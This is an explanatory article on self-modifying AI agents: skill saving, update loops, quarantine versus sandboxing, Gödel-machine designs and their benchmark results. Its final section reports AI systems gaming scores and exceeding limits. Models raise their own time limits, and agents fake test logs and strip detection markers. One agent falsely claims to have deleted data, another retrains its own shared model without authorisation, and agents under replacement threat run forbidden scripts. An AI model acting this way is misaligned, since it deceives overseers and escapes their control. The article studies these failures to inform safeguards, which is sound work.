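# Self-modification and experimental code in AI systems: unexpected effects and quarantine

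## What self-modification, experimental code and quarantine mean

An AI system modifies itself when it changes anything that shapes its own later behaviour: its model's weights, its memory, its tools, its saved procedures, its prompts or its code. Most systems that do this today are agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. The people who run agents also add their own experimental code. Both kinds of change can have unintended effects, so developers have built ways to test changes, hold them back, release them and undo them.

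OpenClaw, an agent that people use for everyday work such as email, offers a small example. On Monday, a user works with the agent to sort and archive messages and draft replies, then asks it to save the routine as a skill named morning-catchup. A skill is a saved procedure that an agent can retrieve and follow in later tasks. In OpenClaw, it is a text file, sometimes with scripts or templates beside it. The agent drafts the skill, and the user approves it. On Tuesday, a new session starts without Monday's conversation, and the agent finds the file and follows it. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* announcement explains that the user's approval matters because a mistake in a skill can recur whenever the agent follows it, while a single bad answer can be ignored.

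Self-modification is an older idea than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to remove the bad ones. The paper also describes the Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. Present-day agents rarely have such a proof. They run the change, score the result and keep the changes that score well, which leaves much more room for error.

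### Operators, agents and two sources of experimental code

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Ren and colleagues call the harness the scaffold, and they count only a lasting change to the model or scaffold as self-improvement. They exclude the conversation so far and half-finished plans because the system usually discards these when the task ends. So the saved file modified the OpenClaw agent, but Monday's conversation did not.

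The operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and is responsible for its experiments. In the inbox case, the operator is the user; elsewhere it may be a company or a laboratory. An experimental subroutine is code or a procedure being tested inside the system, whether written by the operator or by the system itself.

Improvements made by a system's operator are easy to mistake for the results of self-modification. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that searches for better solutions to open scientific problems and can also rewrite its own prompts, tools and skills. The agent made one formal attempt to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, but the automatic checks rejected the attempt on cost. Meanwhile, the operator fixed bugs by hand and three times wrote new search strategies into the system. Ganesan reports that the operator's changes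 were decisive for several results, so it would be wrong to attribute those results to self-modification.

Permissions raise a similar problem, because an agent can change after someone has approved it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the gradual drift in an agent's tools on the operator's side with the abrupt change when an agent installs a software package and gains everything the package can do.

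The two sources sometimes overlap, as with morning-catchup, which the agent wrote at the user's request. OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works* sorts such cases largely by ownership. When the user asks for a change to a skill they own, the agent edits it directly, while skills that the agent captures on its own go through the draft stage.

### Where a change can live

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes an agent's state at step t as A(t) = (weights, memory, tools and skills, workflow). A change can be stored in any of these four parts, and a person who inspects it is much more likely to understand it in some parts than in others.

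**Weights** are the hardest to inspect because they are numbers with no readable text in them. *ENGRAM* (2026) trains an agent's past experience into the model and then archives memory records that the agent may no longer need. The system checks what the model has learned by testing it. In one question-answering experiment, it archived 331 of 600 records, and the score on questions not seen in training went from 71.1 to 70.9. When the experimenters archived all but 13 records straight after training, the score fell to 66.8, which showed that the model had absorbed less than the training alone would have suggested.

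**Memory** holds facts, preferences and records of past events, and Chen and colleagues group the agent's context with it. A person can read the entries, but Tallam (2026) points out in *Layered Mutability* that reading them does not show how strongly each one will influence a later decision.

**Tools and skills** are text or short programs, and are usually the easiest changes to review. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* trains a skill file while the model's weights stay frozen, so the result is a document that a person can read. But Chen and colleagues warn that when an agent distils a skill from earlier work, the text may not show that its source was untrustworthy.

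**Workflow** covers the order of steps, the routing of tasks between models or sub-agents, and the harness code that carries this out. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent rewrite the source code of its harness, because the routing and ordering rules are in that code and not in the skill files and prompts that other systems edit. A programmer can read the changed lines, but it is harder to work out what they do because one change to routing can affect every later task.

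The same instruction can have very different effects depending on where it appears. Chen and colleagues give the example of an instruction to choose the fastest option for a certain user even if it costs more. On a web page, it is an untrusted claim. In long-term memory it becomes a preference, in a workflow it can influence many later tasks, and in the template for a tool call it may determine what the agent buys.

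Tallam puts rough numbers on the difficulty of supervising each layer of an agent, with the formula

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

where μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r how easily someone can reverse a change and o how easily someone can observe it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's written self-description changes constantly but scores only 0.02, since anyone can read it and restore the old text. Memory scores 0.61 and weights that the agent itself can alter score 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, so these figures express an argument and measure nothing.

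An experiment by Tallam does test one part of that argument, that a change in one place can affect another. An agent received a new self-description favouring quick, decisive answers and built up memories under it. Tallam then restored the original, more cautious description but left the memories alone. A second model graded the agent's answers to five tasks and scored their decisiveness at 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 after it and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. Five tasks are few, but the result suggests that an agent's self-description alone is not a reliable guide to its behaviour.

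### The update loop

Chen and colleagues break self-modification into separate steps. In plain notation:

```
trace      = act(A(t), goal, observations)
feedback   = assess(trace, goal, environment)
candidates = propose(A(t), trace, feedback, environment)
choice     = select(candidates, usefulness, permission)
A(t+1)     = update(A(t), choice)
```

In the last step, the update mechanism can commit, revise, ignore or quarantine the chosen change. Selection may also end with no update.

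In the OpenClaw example, the goal is a clear inbox, the trace is the record of what the agent did on Monday, and the feedback is the user's satisfaction and any corrections. The agent uses these to draft morning-catchup, which is a candidate change, meaning a proposed modification that the system has not yet accepted. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation describes close equivalents of all four outcomes. The user can apply the draft, which commits it; ask for a revision, such as also flagging anything marked urgent; reject it, which leaves the agent as it was; or quarantine it, which sets it aside with a stated reason, such as the need for a security review. The skills that the agent will follow on Tuesday differ between A(t) and A(t+1) only after a commit.

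Selection takes two inputs that are easy to confuse. The first is an estimate of how useful the change is, from a scorer (a program, model or person that grades the candidate). The second is evidence that the change is safe and that someone has authorised it. Chen and colleagues insist that the first cannot stand in for the second. For example, clearing one inbox well on one Monday is some evidence that a routine is useful, but it doesn't give the agent permission to archive mail unasked every day, or in a colleague's account.

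The gate is the set of checks a candidate must pass to be accepted. It often includes a held-out test, which is hidden from the system while it prepares the change so that it cannot fit the change to the test. For the same reason, designers try to keep the scorer and the gate in a protected core of code and data that the system may not change. Ganesan calls this core the "kernel" and uses "genome" for everything the agent may edit. Something belongs in the kernel if access to it would let the agent change its own grade.

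Either the agent or its operator can make the choice in this loop. According to the OpenClaw documentation, an agent can by default apply its own draft without a further approval prompt, and an operator who wants the final say has to turn on an approval requirement. An approval step like the one in the Monday example is therefore an optional setting.

After a change is made, the next turn of the loop starts from the altered agent. Suppose a month later the agent models a new skill for a team's shared mailbox on morning-catchup, and writes a summary of both into memory. The new skill and the summary are descendants of the first change, meaning later skills, files, summaries or versions that inherit something from it. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded version. OpenClaw saves recovery data for rollback before it changes a live skill, but restoring one old file leaves the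 descendants in place.

### A sandbox and a quarantine do different jobs

A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can read, write or contact, such as a container with no network connection and no access to the operator's own files. Quarantine is a reversible state in which a change stays in storage for study but has reduced or no influence on the live system. Unlike a sandbox, quarantine applies to what the system has stored, even when no code is running. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish permission to store an item from authority for that item to affect a later decision.

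A sandbox can work as intended while a saved change still causes harm. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started every task in a new container and deleted its files, processes and conversation at the end. Only the skill library passed from one task to the next. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at set points in a programmer's work, that sends local configuration files to a team address. The user also asks the agent to save the hook as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks for a fresh copy of a project, and the agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that sends the configuration file outside. Without the skill, the same request is safe. In their tests, which included planted malicious tasks, all 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method saved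 unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session. Fresh containers could not prevent this because the system was designed to keep the skill library between tasks.

The isolation of a running test can also fail without any known change to an agent's stored state. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the test environment allowed a connection for fetching software packages. That connection became a path to the internet, and the intrusion then spread through outside services with the help of acquired credentials. Chen and colleagues note that the public reports give no direct evidence of an agent updating its own stored state, so even a perfect quarantine for new skills and memories would apparently have had nothing to hold back.

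Both failures could happen in ordinary use of morning-catchup. If the user tests the draft on a copy of the mailbox and the trial goes well, the sandbox has protected the real messages, but a flaw in the skill can still cause trouble once it is live. A trial with access to the real mailbox may delete messages even though the quarantine has worked and the draft is still unapproved.

### What published systems call quarantine

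No common standard defines quarantine for AI systems, and developers use different words for similar states and the same word for different ones. OpenClaw calls a new draft "not active". In Ganesan's system, a change that raises the score by more than 0.3 is "parked for human review", presumably because a jump that large may come from a scoring fault. *EVOMAL* (2026) proposes a skill library with a "quarantine level", where an agent's own skills can't be retrieved until a curator signs them. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) treats the whole problem as "admission control", in which software outside the agent decides what persists.

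All of these holds come before a change takes effect, but others come later. Mao and colleagues use "soft quarantine" for a reversible hold on a skill before the skill is retired, which can apply to a skill the agent has already used. In guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an automatic alarm quarantines suspect memory entries across all downstream agents that might use them.

The meaning of "quarantined" has changed even within one product, OpenClaw. In *Skill workshop plugin*, an earlier version of its documentation, a draft was quarantined if a security scanner had found a critical problem in it. In the later version, the operator or the agent can quarantine any pending draft. In both versions, nobody can apply a quarantined draft directly, so the state is close to a rejection. OpenClaw's "pending" state is closer to quarantine in the sense of a reversible hold.

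Some designs activate a change before they have finished evaluating it. *AgentEvolver* (2026) first checks, in a separate process, that a new component loads and has the right structure. It may then activate the component provisionally and decide whether to keep it based on how it behaves in use.

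## How an AI system writes, tests and keeps changes to itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for a self-modifying program that requires a mathematical proof before every change. The machine starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world and need not work well, and a proof searcher that runs beside it. It also holds axioms, statements in formal logic that describe its hardware, its code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and its utility, meaning the total expected reward over the rest of its lifetime.

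The proof searcher tries pairs of a rewrite and a proof about that rewrite. It looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem, which states that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Once it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The rewrite may even replace the utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

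Under this rule, the machine must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, because the current program's utility includes the value of better rewrites it might find later. The machine therefore does not automatically accept the first small improvement it finds. The proof does not need exact utilities. To justify doubling the speed of one subroutine, for example, it only has to show that the time saved over the machine's life exceeds the time spent making the change.

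The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system covering arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. So a Gödel machine will miss some real improvements even with unlimited computing power. If its time is limited, it will also miss those whose proofs take too long to find. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

For agents that run on language models, even ordinary changes can't be proven beneficial, because a proof would need axioms for how the model reacts to new text, and nobody has those. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. The tool may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, even though it seems obviously useful, and the effect also depends on how the model was trained. Zhang and colleagues therefore make the change and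 score the new version on a benchmark. The score is much weaker evidence than a proof, which would hold wherever its axioms did, because it covers only the tasks in the benchmark.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for deciding which changes a system should keep. Scores are noisy, so a system that tries enough changes will eventually find a useless one that scores well by luck. The method separates the search for a change from the experiment that confirms it, and accepts the change only if the evidence is strong enough to stay within an error budget for the whole series of changes. A tighter budget lets fewer bad changes through, but it also means more missed improvements or more testing.

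### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Zhang and colleagues started from one deliberately simple coding agent, which had a language model with fixed weights (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running shell commands, and an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files. The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified as its benchmark, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects that people have checked can be solved. The system ran for 80 iterations, each of which had five steps and produced one new agent.

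1. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent from an archive of earlier versions. The draw favours agents with high scores and few children.

2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, the solution it submitted, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.

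3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives the request as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is its own. The edited copy is the child.

4. **Run the benchmark.** The child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive goes on to a further 140. The stages save money, since 60 tasks cost about $350.

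5. **Store the child.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not have to beat its parent. About half the children (51.3%) passed this bar, and the system threw the rest away.

Early in this process the agent gave itself a better editing tool, which could show selected lines and replace a single string. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had another model pick the best one.

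In the diagnosis step, o1 sees the private tests, so they are not fully held out, and a feature request could in principle leak the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits by hand and found no hard-coded solutions.

### Choosing a parent

The selection rule gives each agent a weight:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10 × (score - 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + children)
```

The left-hand factor rises steeply as an agent's score passes 50%, and the right-hand factor shrinks with each of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible for selection, since they have nothing left to fix.

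Suppose the archive holds three agents, with these invented scores:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 11% |

A has the best score, but four attempts have already built on it, so B is the most likely choice. Even C, a poor agent, gets picked about one time in nine. If the system picks B, and B's child D scores 45%, D has a 57% chance in the next draw, while B drops to 20%, A to 15% and C to 7%. The system now favors D but can still pick the older agents.

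### Why the archive keeps weak versions

A change that lowers an agent's score can still lead to a better agent later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat all earlier agents. A system that accepted only improvements would have rejected the agent from iteration 4 and ended that line of descent.

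Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the design. The full system reached 50.0% on SWE-bench. When it always chose the best agent as the parent, it reached 39.7%. When it kept only the latest working version, it reached 23.0%, barely above its starting score of 20.0%, because after one bad edit a damaged agent had to make all the later edits. Another variant kept the archive but had the original agent write every edit, and it reached 39.0%. This last result is the paper's best evidence that the agents became better at modifying code as well as at solving the benchmark.

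The order is similar on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, where the full system scored 38.0% and the same three variants scored 30.0%, 14.0% and 28.0%. Three repeated runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over each variant is larger than the usual spread between runs. The paper reports no such spread for SWE-bench, where one run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, so some of the difference there could be due to chance.

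On SWE-bench, the agent started at 20.0% and finished at 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, its score roughly doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are now dated, but they still show how much an agent could add by rewriting the code around a fixed model. The choice of test also matters, since the same agent reached 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. Some drop on the full benchmark is expected when a system picks its best version by the scores on one small set of tasks.

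The improvements carried over to some settings much better than to others. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%, without having trained on it. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot, using o3-mini, gained only about one point there when Claude models replaced o3-mini. Some of its changes presumably made up for weaknesses that the Claude models did not have.

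Later systems have mostly changed how the search picks parents or what evidence informs an edit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the performance of all its descendants, on the reasoning that an agent that solves problems well does not always produce good descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) says that earlier systems base each edit on a single agent's attempt at a single task, and has the editor compare several attempts instead. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that gives an early signal before the full benchmark, and evolves the reviewer together with the coder. Ren and colleagues also group Live-SWE-Agent with these systems; it changes its tools while it is working instead of waiting for a new generation.

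### What a system may edit

People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step, selection rule and archive code, and no agent can change them. The division between fixed and changeable parts is different in three other systems. None of the four systems changes the weights of its language models.

| System | What it may edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The coding agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Diagnosis step, parent selection, archive |
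| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | The agent's whole codebase, including the overseer that watches it | Model weights |
| Hyperagents (2026) | The agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes edits | Parent selection and evaluation, in the main experiments |
| Infinity Machine (2026) | Prompts, tools, skills, saved advice and the editing procedure | Scorers, hidden data, gate, budget, archive |

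**The Self-Improving Coding Agent** has no separate diagnosis model. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let the best agent so far read the archive of earlier versions and their results, choose an improvement and write it. "Best" means highest utility, which combines the benchmark score with cost and speed:

```
U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 - cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 - time/300 s)
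```

Cost and time count only up to those limits, and an agent that runs out of time loses half its utility. A task solved in 120 seconds for $2 scores 0.85 under this formula. A failure after 60 seconds and $1 still scores about 0.43, because half of the formula depends only on cost and time, not on whether the answer is right.

The score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000. It reached 38% at iteration 4, fell to 27% by iteration 8, rose to 47% at iteration 9 and was back at 27% at iteration 13, just before the peak. Each task is worth two points, so some of this variation is noise. The five-minute time limit probably also lowered the early scores, and Robeyns and colleagues say much of the initial gain came from faster editing and lower cost.

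On mathematics and science questions, the agent hardly improved. Its reasoning model alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the whole system averaged 76%. The researchers suspect that crude reasoning aids the agent added interrupted a model that already reasoned well. They also found that early ideas shaped later ones, so a poor first idea, such as an excessive focus on caching open files, could make a whole run worse.

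This system gives the agent more freedom than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A second model, the overseer, checks on the running agent every 30 seconds by default and can send it a message or cancel its work. But the codebase that the agent may improve includes the overseer's code and the definitions of two of the four benchmarks in the main run. The agent could therefore weaken its own supervision by accident while tidying up the code.

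**Hyperagents** can change how they modify themselves, a step that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt is written for a coding agent, and its loop relies on better coders being better at modifying themselves. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at editing its own code as a result. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, describes a program that combines a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent receives the code, the past results and the number of iterations left, and is told to modify any part of the codebase, including itself.

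Hyperagents were tested on two jobs outside coding, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Median scores over five runs, on test tasks the system had not seen, rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 for robotics. Part of the gain in paper review came from learning to produce answers in the required format, which the first agent did not do. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0.0 on both jobs, but reached 0.590 and 0.348 when people rewrote its diagnosis step for each one. The hyperagents' editable procedure did about as well as this manual rewriting, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

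In a transfer experiment, the researchers tested the editing procedure on its own. They moved hyperagents from the earlier runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the meta agent for 50 iterations. The original meta agent produced no improvement in the median run. The evolved one raised the score by 0.630, and by 0.620 when it started from the original task agent, so nearly all of the benefit came from the editing procedure. Among other things, the evolved hyperagents had written a tracker for scores across generations and a memory for conclusions. One memory entry records that a recent change had over-corrected the paper reviewer, which now accepted 94% of papers.

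The advantage of starting with an evolved hyperagent shrank when the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 iterations, runs that started with one reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The head start seems to save time more than it improves the final result.

### The Infinity Machine

One independent researcher, Ganesan, designed The Infinity Machine for a single operator with a laptop and a cloud account. It separates what may change from what may not more clearly than the other three. Agents may edit the genome, which holds prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of advice and the meta agent's instructions. They may not edit the kernel, which keeps its own log of tool calls instead of relying on agents' reports of what they ran.

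The system's two main loops are a discovery loop, which improves solutions to a research problem, and a self-improvement loop, which changes the genome. It is easy to credit one loop with the other's results.

The discovery loop keeps an archive of solutions, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents. The kernel picks a parent solution with almost the same formula, but the midpoint is the average of the three best scores instead of a fixed 50%. For agents A, B and C above, this would lower the midpoint to 37% and raise C's chance of being picked from 11% to 18%. The rule can therefore adapt to hard problems on which every score is low.

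A fresh agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5, called the proposer, gets the parent solution, notes on the problem and a named strategy such as "aggressive rewrite" or "exhaustive small case". A statistical rule chooses the strategy, favouring those that have worked well but still sometimes picking neglected ones. The proposer works in a sandbox for up to about an hour, with a default spending cap of $4. It writes and runs its own search programs and keeps a lab notebook. The kernel then scores the solution in a separate sandbox. Agents see only a public score. If a task has hidden data, a private score on that data is the one that counts. If an exact check is possible, the private score is a second run of the same check.

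The self-improvement loop uses a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the meta agent. The meta agent reads records of recent runs, looks for a weakness and proposes one limited edit to the genome. It also states its evidence, the suspected cause of the weakness and the tasks that should improve. The kernel grades the edited genome, accepts or rejects it based on the grade and the cost, and compares the predictions with the results. A meta agent whose predictions keep failing gets fewer turns.

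The genome can also grow in smaller ways. Lessons from past runs enter the playbook with references to the runs that support them, and later runs raise or lower the confidence in each lesson. A lesson that recurs can become a skill. An agent that lacks a tool can request one, and a sub-agent then writes the tool and its tests, which the kernel reruns. All these changes must pass the same gate.

Over six days in October 2026, Ganesan ran the system on fourteen problems, at a cost of about $180 in model use. The logs cover 104 proposer runs in 27 sessions. Of these runs, 39 beat their parent's public score, 58 equalled it, 2 scored lower and 5 produced nothing valid. Faulty scorers accounted for some or all of the gain in eight of the 39 runs that improved. Four results beat the best published results on open problems in quantum information. One was a circuit that prepares an error-correcting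 code in 44 gates and 6 layers, while the best published circuit with 44 gates needed 8 layers. In a later campaign, proposers redesigned part of a chip and cut its simulated energy per operation by 77.7%.

Ganesan also built an autonomous mode, in which an agent chooses the problem and writes the scorer, and other agents check both. Its three runs cost $27.42 in total, and all tied existing records.

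Ganesan's record is unusually full and includes the failed runs, the faults in the scorers and the operator's own mistakes. But it is a weak measurement of the design, because one person operated the system, one model made all the proposals, and each problem had between one and three sessions. There were no repeated runs with different random seeds and no versions with parts removed, so nobody can tell which features mattered.

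Every discovery also came from the original genome, since the gate had rejected the self-written playbook and the meta agent had proposed no change in an early trial. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the Infinity Machine improves itself on these problems. The discoveries are instead evidence that a strong model can make progress on a research problem if it has an hour, a shell and a reliable scorer.

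## Side effects and score gaming during a trial

During a trial, an experimental subroutine can have side effects, which are effects beyond its task, such as filling a disk or changing a file it wasn't asked to change. It may also raise its score without doing the task, which is score gaming (many researchers say "specification gaming" or "reward hacking"). An operator often notices a side effect because a disk fills up or a service stops working. Gaming is harder to notice because the only sign may be a better score.

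### Actions beyond the task

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to a written paper. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), Lu, Lu and colleagues explain that a language model starts with a small working experiment, edits the code and runs it. If the code fails or takes too long, the model receives the error and can try again. Lu and colleagues placed few restrictions on what the code could do, and they describe three kinds of incident:

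- In one run, the model wrote experiment code that launched itself again. The number of running processes kept growing until a person stepped in.
- In another run, the code saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network in training, after every update step. The copies took up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- In some runs that exceeded the time limit, the model tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

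The relaunching code and the excess checkpoints look like ordinary programming mistakes. The edits to the time limit are closer to gaming. When a model's only feedback is that its run timed out, raising the limit and speeding up the experiment both solve the problem, and raising the limit takes less work. An operator can therefore rely on a limit only if the agent cannot edit the code that sets it. Lu and colleagues give no rate for these incidents, and the models they used are long out of date, so the incidents are useful as examples but can't show how often current agents behave this way.

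Some side effects occur when an agent lacks the right tool for a task. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that had to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client. It did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone. In other cases, agents reported that they had deleted confidential information when the data was still accessible.

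TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio of how often coding agents broke an explicit rule while trying to finish a stalled task. Nine agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a token secret. A forum of 24 other agents held the solution, but to enter it they had to hand over the token and run a setup script. Over 181 trials, agents gave away the token in 15% of runs and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. Of the agents that had heard that failure would lead to their replacement, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others.

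These rates don't apply to everyday work, because the researchers set up the task so that reaching the solution required the forbidden action. But the comparison with ordinary forums shows that AI systems can follow a written rule reliably in one setting and much less reliably in another.

### An agent that retrained its own model

In September 2026 Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published an experiment in which a coding agent changed the weights of the model it was running on (*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*). The experiment used one open-weights model, which anyone can download and alter, in two roles. One instance powered the coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented, and at the start it scored 0% on held-out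 kelp queries.

The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, training tools, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new version. It traced the problem to the shared model, trained it further and deployed the new version. Because the agent and the application loaded the same model, the agent had also changed future instances of itself.

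Irregular's summary describes how often agents proposed training but gives no figures. Agents proposed it more often when they had the tools and weights for it, and less often when the application itself had a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiment shows that an agent can do this without instructions and which conditions make it more likely, but it doesn't give a rate that an operator could apply to another system.

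The agent's choice to train the model was understandable, since the model had never seen kelp, and an engineer might have done the same. But the update affected every service that used the shared model, not just the application being repaired. Irregular showed that such an update could make the model absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source, and could also remove a refusal the model had learned. Training a model and deploying it can each be legitimate, as Irregular notes, but here nobody had separately authorised doing both.

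### How a EURISKO heuristic took credit for others' discoveries

Score gaming by self-modifying programs is more than forty years old. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO rewrote its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each heuristic and each concept had a number called its Worth, up to 1,000, and the program recorded which heuristics had contributed to a discovery. If the discovery proved valuable, those heuristics gained Worth, and the program then spent more time on them.

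Lenat described an example of score gaming in papers on EURISKO from 1983 and 1984. H59, one of the first heuristics that the program created, quickly reached a Worth of almost 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why H59 was so valuable until he watched it run. Whenever another heuristic produced a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for discoveries it had not made.

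The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could have changed an ordinary safeguard too. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This is an early version of what later designers call a protected core.

A protected core has to cover the records that a scorer relies on as well as the scorer itself. In the case of H59, the code that calculates credit worked exactly as Lenat had written it. But its input, the list of discoverers, contained false information, and a heuristic could edit that list.

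EURISKO also succeeded under rules written by outsiders. In 1981 it designed a fleet of many stationary, lightly armoured ships that won a national tournament of the space game Traveller. The organisers changed the rules extensively, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with much the same strategy, because the new rules still allowed players to destroy their own ships. This shows how easily a search can find another gap after someone closes the first, although it was not gaming in the strict sense since winning was the task.

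### How the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a modern case of an agent tampering with a scorer's input. Its coding agents sometimes pretended to use a tool. In one example, an agent should have run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works, but it wrote a fake log of the tests passing instead. The log became part of the text that the agent worked from, so the agent later treated its untested changes as tested.

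The researchers then tried to use self-modification to solve the problem. They added special markers to the agent's tool use, wrote a function that used the markers to detect false claims, and asked the system to improve its score on that function. In many cases it proposed real solutions, but in some it removed the markers, although the researchers had explicitly told it not to. Without the markers, the function could not detect false claims and reported success, giving one such version a perfect score.

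Sakana AI does not say how many versions did this. The researchers noticed it because the system records every change and the version it came from, so they could look up what the high-scoring version had altered. The weakness resembles EURISKO's, since in both programs the scored component could edit something its score depended on.

### Four incidents in the Infinity Machine

The Infinity Machine keeps its scorers and its records of tool calls in a kernel that agents cannot edit, so a proposer could not copy H59's method. The proposers instead exploited faults in what the scorers measured. Ganesan describes four incidents on three of the fourteen problems.

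**Adding numbers with one parameter.** The task was to build the smallest transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that could add two ten-digit numbers. Size was measured in parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. An earlier proposer had found a genuine design with five. In the next session, proposers got the count down to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four values into the program as constants, which the counter didn't include. The model still added correctly. Ganesan introduced a stricter count, which put the total back at five.

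**Partial credit for a code that did not exist.** Another task asked for a larger quantum error-correcting code on seven qubits. The best confirmed code had size K = 24, and nobody knew whether 25 or 26 was possible. A candidate counted as a code only if its error r was below 10⁻⁹. To guide the search, the scorer also gave partial credit to candidates with larger errors:

```
value = (K - 1) + 0.999 × (-log10(r) / 9)
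```

The term in brackets always stayed between 0 and 1. A proposer submitted a candidate with K = 25 and r = 0.072. Its error was about 72 million times the permitted maximum, but its value was 24 + 0.999 × 0.127, or about 24.13. This invalid candidate therefore ranked above the genuine code, which had a value of 24. Ganesan changed the formula so that partial credit starts only when r is below 0.01. The search never found a real code of size 25.

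**Impossible planets.** The other two incidents came from a search for new planets in data from TESS, a NASA space telescope that records the brightness of stars. A planet passing in front of its star causes a small dip in brightness, called a transit. A program called the referee checked claims and awarded credit. Under an early referee, proposers submitted glitches in the data as transits with depths of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. They also submitted sudden steps in brightness and about 90 eclipsing binaries, which are pairs of stars that pass in front of each other and are easy to find. Ganesan added physical limits and further tests.

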